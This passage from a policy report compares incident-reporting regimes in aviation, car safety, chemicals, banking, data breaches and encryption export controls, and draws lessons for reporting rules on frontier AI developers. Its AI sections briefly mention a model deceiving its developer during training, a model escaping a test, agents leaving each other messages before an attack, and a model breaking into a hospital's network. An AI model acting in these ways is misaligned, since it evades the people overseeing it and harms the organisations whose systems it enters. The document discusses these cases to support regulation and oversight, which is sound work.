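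The immunity is fairly narrow. The FAA can still find that the person broke a rule, and AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, says the finding stays on their record. The immunity does not protect reckless pilots, and because it excludes accidents, it mainly encourages people to report events that could have gone worse.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but it can alert those with the power to do so. By the end of 2023 it had received almost 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misinterpret in bad weather. Another led the FAA to correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern. NASA also prints extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, so pilots can learn from other people's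 mistakes and see that somebody read their reports.

The evidence that this reporting system prevents accidents is mostly indirect. NASA's figures measure its own output, and nobody can count the crashes that a corrected chart prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better engines, training and collision warnings account for much of the improvement. Countries including Britain, Canada, Brazil and Japan have set up similar systems, which suggests that aviation authorities find the reports useful.

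### Why the counts do not measure accident rates

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. The number rose because submitting a report became easier and more people knew about the immunity, not because flying became 22 times more dangerous. Between 2019 and 2020 the yearly total fell by 39%, mainly because the pandemic had grounded many aircraft.

The reports are also a skewed sample, because someone who has just broken a rule has more reason to file than someone who noticed a hazard and avoided it. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article for the industry, advises caution about statistics based only on the number of reports.

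NASA tried to measure rates separately by surveying pilots about what had happened on their recent flights. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that a National Academies committee reviewed the data and concluded that they should not be used to measure rates or trends. The committee found many implausible answers. Some pilots said they had flown 300 to 650 flight legs in 60 days, and even 300 would mean five flights a day without a day off.

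### Honda's missing claims

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after a series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres. The act created an early-warning system for car defects. Every quarter, manufacturers must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, every claim they receive that a vehicle killed or injured somebody. They must also send counts of complaints and warranty claims, and copies of certain field reports, which are accounts of failures from staff and others outside the dealerships.

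The Department of Transportation announced in January 2015 that Honda had failed to report 1,729 death and injury claims between 2003 and 2014. Honda had reported 1,114 in the same period, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*. It therefore reported only 39% of its claims over eleven years, despite a clear legal duty to report them. Honda blamed errors in data entry and computer coding, according to Automotive Fleet.

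*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes an unnamed manufacturer whose figures match Honda's. Two NHTSA employees telephoned the company in late 2011 or early 2012 because its early-warning data did not agree with the deaths and injuries it had reported for an air bag recall. The company never fully explained the difference, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company came forward in October 2014.

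The auditors found that this was typical. NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check early-warning reports. The head of its defects office said the agency relied on the "honor system". Requests for the documents behind manufacturers' figures had fallen from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014, because staff were too busy.

Congress had capped the fine at $35 million, so NHTSA fined Honda twice, once for the death and injury claims and once for missing warranty data (WVPE's *Honda Fined $70 Million for Underreporting Deaths and Injuries*). The first fine was about $20,000 for each missing claim. Honda also agreed to write proper reporting procedures, train its staff and pay for two outside audits, according to NHTSA. These measures may have done more to improve reporting than the fines, if data entry really was the problem.

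### How NHTSA missed the General Motors defect

General Motors (GM) sent NHTSA many reports on cars with a faulty ignition switch, but the agency missed the defect for a decade. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the air bags. Between 2003 and 2013, GM submitted about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on models it later recalled, though many of these probably concerned other faults. Drivers submitted over 9,000 complaints. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* puts the toll at at least 124 deaths.

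The way GM classified the reports was part of the problem. In March 2005 a GM employee reported that a Chevrolet Cobalt had stalled on a highway when the driver's knee hit the key holder. GM filed this report under "Engine and Engine Cooling", a similar one from 2007 under "Electrical", and a service bulletin on the same fault under "Steering". The rules offered 24 codes for vehicles with more than 15,000 components, and NHTSA declined to advise manufacturers on which to use. Some other manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire".

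But NHTSA also had a single document that identified the switch as the likely reason the air bags had not inflated in a fatal crash. It was a Wisconsin state trooper's report, which GM sent to the agency in 2007. Two agency employees reviewed the file, but neither recorded the link. That November a panel decided not to investigate the air bags, partly because its members misunderstood when air bags were supposed to inflate. The employee who was meant to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

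The office had too few people to read what it received. By 2014, one employee was doing the first screening of about 330 complaints a day in roughly half his working time, which left less than 45 seconds for each if that half was four hours. He passed about one in ten to colleagues, several of whom had no training in the parts they covered. From 2012, GM sent most documents in a newer word-processing format that NHTSA's screening software could not read. Staff had reviewed only one of 13 possibly relevant field reports before the 2014 recall, and did not notice the software problem until afterwards.

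GM was also partly to blame. In its own review, quoted in Claims Journal's *Auto Safety Agency Plans Aggressive Enforcement of Auto Recalls* (2015), NHTSA said that GM had often given very little information in its answers and claimed legal privilege, and that the agency had not pushed for more. GM paid $35 million over its handling of the recall, half of what Honda paid for its missing reports (*Government Fines Honda $70 Million*, 2015).

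A later audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA has since reorganised the office and modernised its data systems. But Global News reports that 26 of the 27 investigations the auditors sampled from 2018 and 2019 still missed the agency's own time limits.

### The crash-reporting order for automated driving

NHTSA took a simpler approach to automated cars, ordering 108 companies in June 2021 to report certain crashes within 24 hours (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). The order covers self-driving cars and cars that steer and control their own speed while a human driver supervises. A 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023).

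Another amendment, in force since June 2025, dropped the one-day deadline. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company has five days to report a crash in which somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies to a crash that leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Companies report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly, and can leave out some minor ones, such as when another vehicle bumps a stationary car and causes $1,000 or less in damage.

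These triggers require very little judgement. The deadline runs from when the company learns of an alleged crash from any source, including a news story, even if it has not checked the facts. NHTSA says it chose this rule to hear about crashes while the evidence was fresh. It expects 110 companies to file about 9,600 reports a year, with each report taking roughly two hours.

NHTSA now looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news coverage and drivers' complaints. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* argued in 2025 that the new version still did too little about under-reporting. In May 2026 NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification and for adding near misses or each fleet's mileage. Without mileage, nobody can tell from the reports alone whether one company's cars crash more often than another's. NHTSA accepts this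 limitation because it collects the reports to identify crashes to investigate.

### Cruise's account of its October 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

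Cruise left the dragging out of its accounts to several authorities. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise employees told NHTSA officials about the crash by video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a recording, but technical problems kept the officials from seeing the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but its written report that afternoon omitted the dragging, and so did its follow-up report on 11 October. Cruise did not correct the record until 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

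California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had less information. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the video DMV officials saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. They learned about the dragging from another government agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

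The fines came later and were small:

| Authority | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | September 2024 |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000, with prosecution deferred for three years | November 2024 |

The state commission fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. All three fines together came to about $2.1 million, while the suspension immediately closed Cruise's business in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. The crash itself and the company's wider losses contributed to that decision, along with the false reports.

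NHTSA also made Cruise report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety targets. This is a sensible response to a false report, because a regulator that has been misled has good reason to require more information than usual. Frontier AI developers hold no comparable permit that California could suspend.

### What the better systems do differently

Clear reporting triggers help both companies and regulators. A company knows whether an air bag inflated, and NHTSA can prove it later. Regulators would find it much harder to show that a manufacturer chose the wrong one of 24 codes, or that a doctor should have suspected a drug of causing harm. In AI law, New York's reasonable-belief test is closer to the crash-reporting order than California's reliance on discovery. But under both states' definitions, the developer must judge whether deception by a model materially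 increased the risk of catastrophe. A trigger such as "the model entered another organisation's computer system without permission" would be easier to apply.

Agencies also need staff to read the reports. In 2023 NASA received 408 reports per working day and had two experienced analysts look at each one. That was not many more than the 330 complaints a day that one NHTSA employee was screening part-time in 2014. More data would have done little to help NHTSA in the General Motors case, since it already held a document that named the switch.

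NASA's system also has weaknesses. People decide for themselves what to report, and NASA doesn't check what they say. This is tolerable because NASA uses the reports to find hazards, not to punish anyone. A regulator that wants to hold a company to account needs an independent record, such as the full video in the Cruise case or the recall data that exposed Honda's omissions.

It is difficult to use the same reports both to hold people accountable and to learn from mistakes, because people are less frank when an admission can be used against them. In American aviation, airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them, while NASA separately collects confidential accounts of lesser events. Similarly, the law could require AI developers to report defined incidents to a regulator, and let their staff send confidential accounts of near misses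 to a body that cannot punish anyone.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

As with cars, a defect that one user finds in an AI model may affect every other user, because every copy of the model has the same weights. A report from one customer can therefore protect millions. AI developers can also keep detailed logs, much as self-driving cars record their crashes. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an agency could read every report carefully with a fairly small staff.

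Confidentiality is much harder to protect in AI than in aviation because there are so few developers. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands. If an engineer at one of five laboratories reported that a model had escaped a particular kind of test, the other four would probably guess which company was involved, and the engineer's managers might guess who had written the report. A neutral body could publish only the general lesson, or wait until several companies had reported something similar. A legal ban on retaliation would still be needed, because managers might identify the engineer even with the name removed.

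The worst AI events are also too rare for statistics to help. A drug regulator can look for the same reaction among thousands of patients, while an AI regulator may never see the same catastrophe twice. Suppose that five developers operate for two years without a catastrophe, which gives ten developer-years of experience. Even if each developer had a 26% chance of causing one every year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none:

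(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05

A clean record of that length rules out only a very large risk, so regulators have to learn from less serious events, as aviation does. NHTSA reasonably left near misses out of its order, because cars have so many of them and there are plenty of real crashes to study. Neither is true of frontier AI. The United crew's mistake came six weeks before the TWA crash, and OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving each other messages about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

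Reports about AI are harder to check against a second source than reports about cars. A serious crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle, a police report and perhaps a hospital record. If a model deceives its developer during training, there may be no evidence outside the developer's logs.

Counts of AI incidents will need the same caution as NASA's counts of aviation incidents, because they depend on how hard each developer looks for incidents. An incident report would be much more informative if the developer also had to state how many runs it had reviewed and how it had searched them.

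## Evidence from chemicals, banking and data breaches

A developer may have an alarming test result to report before any accident has happened. American chemical companies have had to report similar findings since 1977, but many kept studies for years without reporting them. American banks must report customers they suspect of crime, and they file millions of reports a year, far more than investigators follow up. Reporting by companies that lose personal data falls somewhere between the chemical companies' under-reporting and the banks' over-reporting.

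### The duty to report a chemical's risks

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act covers any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If the company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless it knows EPA already has the information.

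EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains the test for what a company must report. The company considers how serious an effect is and how likely it is, and the more serious the effect, the less the likelihood matters. If animals in a study develop tumours or have offspring with birth defects, the company should report the result even if it believes nobody is exposed to the chemical. The result doesn't have to prove the risk exists. EPA had found that some companies were weighing each bad result against all their other evidence and wrongly deciding that it didn't have to be reported.

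SB 53 mostly requires reports after harm has occurred, whereas section 8(e) requires a report as soon as there is good evidence of risk. A similar rule for AI would cover a test showing that an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon. EPA's experience suggests that such a rule should list results that developers must always report, because a company judging evidence about its own product has a strong interest in finding it reassuring.

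### The 1991 amnesty

Companies told EPA that its high penalties discouraged anyone from checking old files. The law allowed up to $25,000 for each day of delay, so withholding a study for ten years could in theory cost a company more than $90 million.

In February 1991, EPA offered a one-time Compliance Audit Program. A company that signed up had to search its files and submit every reportable study. It paid $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. A company reached the cap with 67 human studies or 167 others and could submit the rest at no extra charge, so a company with a large backlog had little financial reason to withhold any of it. EPA could still penalize a participant for leaving out a study, and it warned companies that didn't join that it would actively pursue violations. EPA (1991) later agreed to consider extra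 time for companies with a large volume of records.

The programme brought in thousands of studies after 14 years of compulsory reporting, which is strong evidence that the ordinary duty had not worked. Nobody knows how many studies companies still kept back, so the share they had withheld can't be calculated. Several companies paid the full $1 million, so each had at least 67 unreported studies.

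### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont began using PFOA, a synthetic chemical that persists in the body for years, to make Teflon products at a West Virginia plant in 1951. In 1981 it studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta, but it did not tell EPA. By the late 1980s it also knew that tap water near the plant contained more PFOA than DuPont's own guideline allowed. In 1997 EPA made a request under the plant's waste permit for all known toxicological information on PFOA, and DuPont left the 1981 data out of its answer.

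DuPont had joined the amnesty and settled under it in 1996, but it did not submit the 1981 data. According to EPA (2005), the agency received the data in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents by suing the company over contaminated drinking water.

EPA calculated the largest penalty it could seek for withholding the 1981 data, and how far that would fall if DuPont won either of two legal arguments:

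| Ruling | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Full daily rate for nearly 20 years | $183.8 million |
| Full daily rate, but only for days within five years of the complaint | $16.6 million |
| Nearly 20 years, but the omission did not directly disrupt EPA's work | $6.1 million |

No judge had ever imposed the full daily rate under section 8(e). In December 2005 EPA settled this and seven other counts for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million that DuPont would spend on environmental projects. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that DuPont admitted no liability. The fine was the largest administrative penalty in EPA's history and equaled about three and a half hours of DuPont's sales that year.

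The amnesty had weakened part of the case against DuPont. EPA had amended its terms several times, and DuPont argued that one amendment excused it from reporting the contaminated water. The judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. An amnesty for AI developers would need to state precisely which tests and incidents it covered.

EPA said that companies sent in significantly more risk information after it filed the complaint in 2004. This suggests that one public case can prompt other companies to report, although EPA gave no figures and was defending its settlement. The effect on DuPont is less clear, since in 2010 it paid another $3.3 million to settle claims that it had failed to report possible health risks from its chemicals, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

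### What EPA could do with the reports

*Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history by former EPA officials and other specialists, reports that companies made more than 20,000 substantial-risk submissions between 1977 and 2016. Its best example is PFOS, a relative of PFOA used in stain repellents. Reports in the late 1990s showed that it was toxic to animals and present in people and wildlife worldwide. The American manufacturer agreed to stop making it, and EPA then restricted about 270 related chemicals.

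EPA had much more trouble when a company would not cooperate. A court overturned most of its asbestos ban in 1991. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by the auditing office of Congress, found that the act's high legal standards usually discouraged EPA from using its powers to limit chemicals. Congress did not relax those standards until 2016. An AI regulator could face the same problem if it had a right to safety results but no practical way to restrict a model.

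The public often learned less than EPA did. An older review summarised by EDF, an environmental group, found that companies claimed confidentiality in more than 25% of section 8(e) notices, and 80% of those claims covered the name of the chemical. In at least a fifth of the notices, therefore, the public could not see which chemical posed the reported risk.

### Suspicious activity reports

An American bank that suspects a transaction involves crime must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The bank must not tell the customer, and the law protects it from being sued for reporting. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious.

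FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. It also counts 21.5 million cash reports. Banks review many more transactions than they report. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of its members, found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

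### How many reports investigators use

There is no single reliable figure for how often law enforcement uses the reports. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on their use of the reports or its effect on cases. The available estimates measure different things. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10% of the reports they received. The American figures come from the Bank Policy Institute's survey, FinCEN, and a GAO study of 167 million cash reports.

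| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports that led investigators to contact the bank, 2017 | Median of 4% | Misses investigators who read a report without contacting the bank |
| Tax agency's criminal investigations that began with a bank filing, 2025 | 11.7% | Misses filings that helped later in a case |
| The same agency's new cases whose main subject appeared in a filing, 2025 | 88.6% | Doesn't show whether the filing mattered |
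| Cash reports filed in 2014–2023 that investigators opened through FinCEN's portal | 5.4% | Leaves out agencies' own systems, and opening a report may not mean reading it |

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, uses the tax agency's figures to argue that the reports have lost value for four years in a row. But the share of investigations that begin with a filing can also fall because the agency finds more cases in other ways. Investigators mostly use the reports as an archive, which they searched nearly 64 million times in fiscal year 2025. In GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72% of staff surveyed at six federal agencies said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

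The cash reports seem more numerous than necessary, even as an archive. Investigators opened fewer than 7% of them through the portal within five years. GAO surveyed agencies with access to the reports and estimated that 64% could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports alone. A trigger that requires no judgement, such as $10,000 in cash, is easy to enforce but can produce a lot of information about lawful behaviour.

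### Why banks file defensively

A bank can face a heavy penalty for failing to report a criminal, but reporting an innocent customer takes only some staff time. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank. Regulators also cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018, according to regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020), though few of these violations involved serious weaknesses.

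The staff time is hard to pin down. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours for each report, and the Bank Policy Institute 21.41 hours, as Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* explains. The higher figure comes from 15 large banks, according to the Bank Policy Institute (2024), which lobbies for lighter rules. But suppose it is right, that an hour costs $100, and that missing a report could lead to a $1 million penalty. The bank should file if the chance of being penalised for not filing is above:

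$2,141 ÷ $1,000,000 ≈ 0.2%

On FinCEN's estimate the figure is 0.02%. Either way, a bank has good reason to report customers who are almost certainly innocent.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how fines affect banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Banks know more about their customers than the government does, and the government uses their reports to choose whom to investigate. As fines for missed reports rise, banks also report transactions that are less suspicious, until the reports no longer help the government distinguish between customers. Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a small fee for each report. Charging AI developers such a fee would be a mistake unless they were already reporting too much.

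Filing a report can also protect a bank that does nothing else. BuzzFeed News, which investigated a large leak of these reports, wrote that banks could flag a suspicious transaction, process it anyway and keep the profit with little fear of prosecution. An AI law should therefore state that reporting a dangerous model does not entitle the developer to keep running it.

Rules meant to reduce filing can fail for the same reason. Banks may exempt some business customers from cash reports, but large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom do so because an exemption takes more time and carries more compliance risk than a report. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* notes that regulators issued guidance in October 2025 that addressed how banks should document a decision not to file. Under the guidance, banks need not document every such decision, so not filing takes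 a little less work.

### The 72-hour rule for data breaches

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify its national data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It does not have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must record every breach so that the authority can check compliance. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

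The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 443 breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2026, 22% more than the year before. Reporting varies greatly by country. In the year to January 2025, Dutch organisations filed about 33,500 notifications and German ones about 27,800, although Germany has more than four times as many people. Dutch organisations probably don't lose data five times as often per person, so either the Dutch report many trivial breaches or the Germans leave many out. The counts alone don't show which.

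Authorities have had to decide when a company becomes aware of a breach. Twitter's American parent company identified a possible breach by early January 2019, but its Irish subsidiary, which had to report it, heard about it only on 7 January and notified the authority the next day. The Irish regulator ruled that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January and fined it €450,000 for notifying late and keeping poor records. Under a similar rule for AI, the reporting period would begin when a developer's safety team had the facts, even if its lawyers had not yet heard.

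Regulators usually punish poor security much more heavily than poor reporting. When the Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million in 2024 over a Facebook breach, only €11 million was for an incomplete notification and inadequate records. Most of the rest was for failing to build data protection into the product. This difference in fines can make it look cheaper for a company not to report a breach.

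### Whether companies disclose, and what changes afterwards

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) used American share prices to study whether listed companies withhold information about cyberattacks. They compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month when a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders uncovered one. They concluded that companies tend to withhold the more serious attacks. Part of the larger fall may be investors' reaction to the concealment itself, and the study could not include attacks that nobody ever discovered.

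In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000, treated the payment as a reward for finding a security flaw, and kept the theft secret for a year. It later paid American states $148 million, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

Breach notification laws seem to reduce harm, though not by much. Because American states adopted these laws in different years, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) could compare reported identity theft before and after each law with the trend in other states. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. The reduction could come from better security or from customers who cancelled their cards after a warning. Raviv Murciano-Goroff (2019) tested the first explanation by tracking the age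 of web-server software at more than 200,000 American organisations. He found that California's law led companies to use only slightly newer software.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and requiring a report only when a breach is likely to pose a high risk to people. This would reduce trivial reports but also give companies more room to decide that a breach is not serious enough to report.

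### The US cyber incident law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It gives companies in critical sectors 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident once they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

Companies do not have to report until a final rule defining who and what the law covers takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. Many companies and some members of Congress said this was far too broad. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and set a new target of May 2026, more than four years after the law passed. New York and Illinois avoided most of this delay by writing their definitions and deadlines into their acts.

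CIRCIA gives companies a good reason to report on time, because they lose legal protection by waiting. Regulators generally can't use a report to take action against the company that filed it, and the report is exempt from public records requests. If a company doesn't report, CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena, and CISA may share the subpoenaed information with regulators and prosecutors.

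CIRCIA, like China's rules on network incidents, requires the organisation whose systems suffer an incident to report it, so a developer whose model broke into a hospital's network would not have to report the break-in.

### Whether AI developers would report too little or too much

Banks report on their customers, so the reports seldom embarrass the banks. DuPont had a reason to keep quiet that banks don't, because it would have been reporting on its own product. An AI developer would also be reporting on its own product, and it holds most of the evidence and has little to fear from California's penalties.

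Too little reporting is therefore the more likely problem, especially for the most serious results. Too many reports would also be easy to manage. If five companies each filed 100 reports a year, an agency would receive two per working day, whereas financial institutions file about 19,000 suspicious activity reports per working day. Thomson Reuters notes that a few large institutions file most of those, and expects AI agents to increase the volume. AI developers could also automate their reporting and send a regulator every alert from their monitoring systems, but a regulator overseeing five companies could phone them and ask for more selective reports.

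The risk of over-reporting is greater in the EU, where the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. A cautious legal department there might submit long reports that mention every conceivable risk, which could hide an important result as effectively as leaving it out. The AI Office could limit this by requiring a short summary that ranks the most worrying results.

For AI, it makes sense to start with a fairly broad reporting duty and narrow it if the agency receives too many reports, because an agency can detect over-reporting more easily than under-reporting. EPA could not tell what was missing from its files until it offered the amnesty, and even then the 1981 data came out only after a lawsuit.

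## Evidence from export controls on encryption

Export controls on encryption are the closest precedent for licensing software exports. Until 1996, the United States classed most software that could keep messages secret as a munition. It dropped most licensing requirements in 2000. By then, foreign companies sold hundreds of competing products, and some judges had ruled that computer code was speech.

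### Licences for weaker keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key, in effect a very large number, can read it. An attacker with no better method has to try the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number to try. Long keys therefore seriously hinder agencies that intercept foreign communications.

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study requested by Congress, describes the old licensing system, under which exporters needed approval from the State Department. The department had no deadline for deciding, could refuse on very general grounds and often kept its reasons secret. No court could review a refusal. The National Security Agency (NSA) examined products and negotiated changes to them, often before the company formally applied.

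A mass-market program could be exempt from this system if its keys were no longer than 40 bits and it met some other conditions. The State Department described these conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without public comment. Banks could get stronger encryption for money transactions, and American firms could usually get licences to use it in their own foreign offices.

A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke one in eight days on a single $83,000 computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. Trying every key would have taken:

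2^40 ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

At that speed, a 56-bit key could have taken about 2,750 years to break, but a purpose-built machine broke one in under three days in 1998. The council's committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

In November 1996, President Clinton's *Executive Order 13026* (White House, 1996) gave the Commerce Department control over exports of most encryption products. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for officials with legal authority to obtain the keys. The order also declared that an export could harm national security even if foreign companies already sold something comparable. This is the stricter of the two tests Hoefer identifies for AI models.

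### How software got out anyway

US export rules covered electronic copies of encryption software but not printed ones. In 1997 Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, asked whether he could post some encryption programs on his website. Officials told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. That year, supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, exported its source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. An earlier version had spread abroad over the internet in 1991.

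Companies had other legal ways around the export controls. According to the National Research Council, an American firm could sell a product without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which would add the encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security, an American firm, announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software.

Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption software. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms with keys longer than 56 bits. One of the paper's examples is Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 Brokat had half of the European internet banking market, though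 it had barely existed four years earlier.

Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that opposed the controls, helped fund the survey. The survey's count of products also does not show how many people used them. Three years earlier, the council's committee had found serious faults in several foreign products, some of which accepted single-character keys. But the committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged the two groups similar in quality.

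### Lost sales and weaker security at home

Nobody produced a reliable estimate of what the controls cost American companies. One industry association cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, and another estimated that year that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The council's committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Part of the difficulty was defining a lost sale, since a foreign customer might never ask an American company for a bid, and might have avoided it because of price rather than the controls.

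The controls also weakened encryption for Americans, even though they could legally use any strength. Netscape limited the downloadable version of its web browser to encryption weak enough to export because foreigners could download it too. It sold a stronger version in shops, but far more Americans used the download. Other companies found it too expensive to market and support two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker one everywhere.

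Some of these weak keys remained a security problem long after the rules changed. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two agree on an encryption method. The protocols of the 1990s included "export-grade" options, such as 512-bit RSA keys. RSA keys are a different kind of key from the 40-bit ones and must be much longer to be safe. Many website operators never removed the export-grade options.

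In 2015 researchers in Europe and at Microsoft discovered an attack called FREAK. According to a CERT Coordination Center notice, an attacker positioned between a browser and a website could ask the website for an export-grade key, and some browsers would accept it even though they had not requested one. The attacker still had to break the key, which the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Attack of the week* (2015) that experts had generally considered too much work to repeat for every connection. But many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so breaking it once was enough to attack many connections.

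Censys' *The FREAK Attack* shows that 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to the attack in early March 2015. The NSA's website was among those affected. Two later attacks also exploited old weak encryption, and the slide deck *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* estimates that they affected 8% and 25% of popular sites. These figures measure exposure, and nobody knows how many people attackers harmed. Software makers and website operators share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the weak options. But without the export rules, designers would have had little reason to include those options.

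### What the controls achieved

Officials who defended the controls told the council's committee that the spread of encryption would inevitably reduce what intelligence agencies could read. They wanted to delay this, and to learn about and influence commercial products in the meantime.

The committee agreed that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign competitors built encryption into ordinary programs such as word processors. Most people use the security that comes with their software, so a foreign program they had to find and install separately was a poor substitute. Anyone abroad could download strong encryption code for free, which is why the Cato Institute called export controls "futile" at best. They were futile against a determined spy or criminal, but they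 still limited encryption among the many people who would never have looked for the code.

The length of the delay is unknown. Few people used encryption in the United States either, so lack of interest explains some of the slow growth abroad. Major powers made their own encryption, so the controls on American products did little to expose their most important secrets.

There is stronger evidence that the government learned about products. Companies that wanted to export had to explain their products in detail and sometimes hand over source code. Foreign companies were much less likely to do this. The government's advantage depended on American companies dominating the market, so controls that helped foreign competitors could eventually leave it knowing less.

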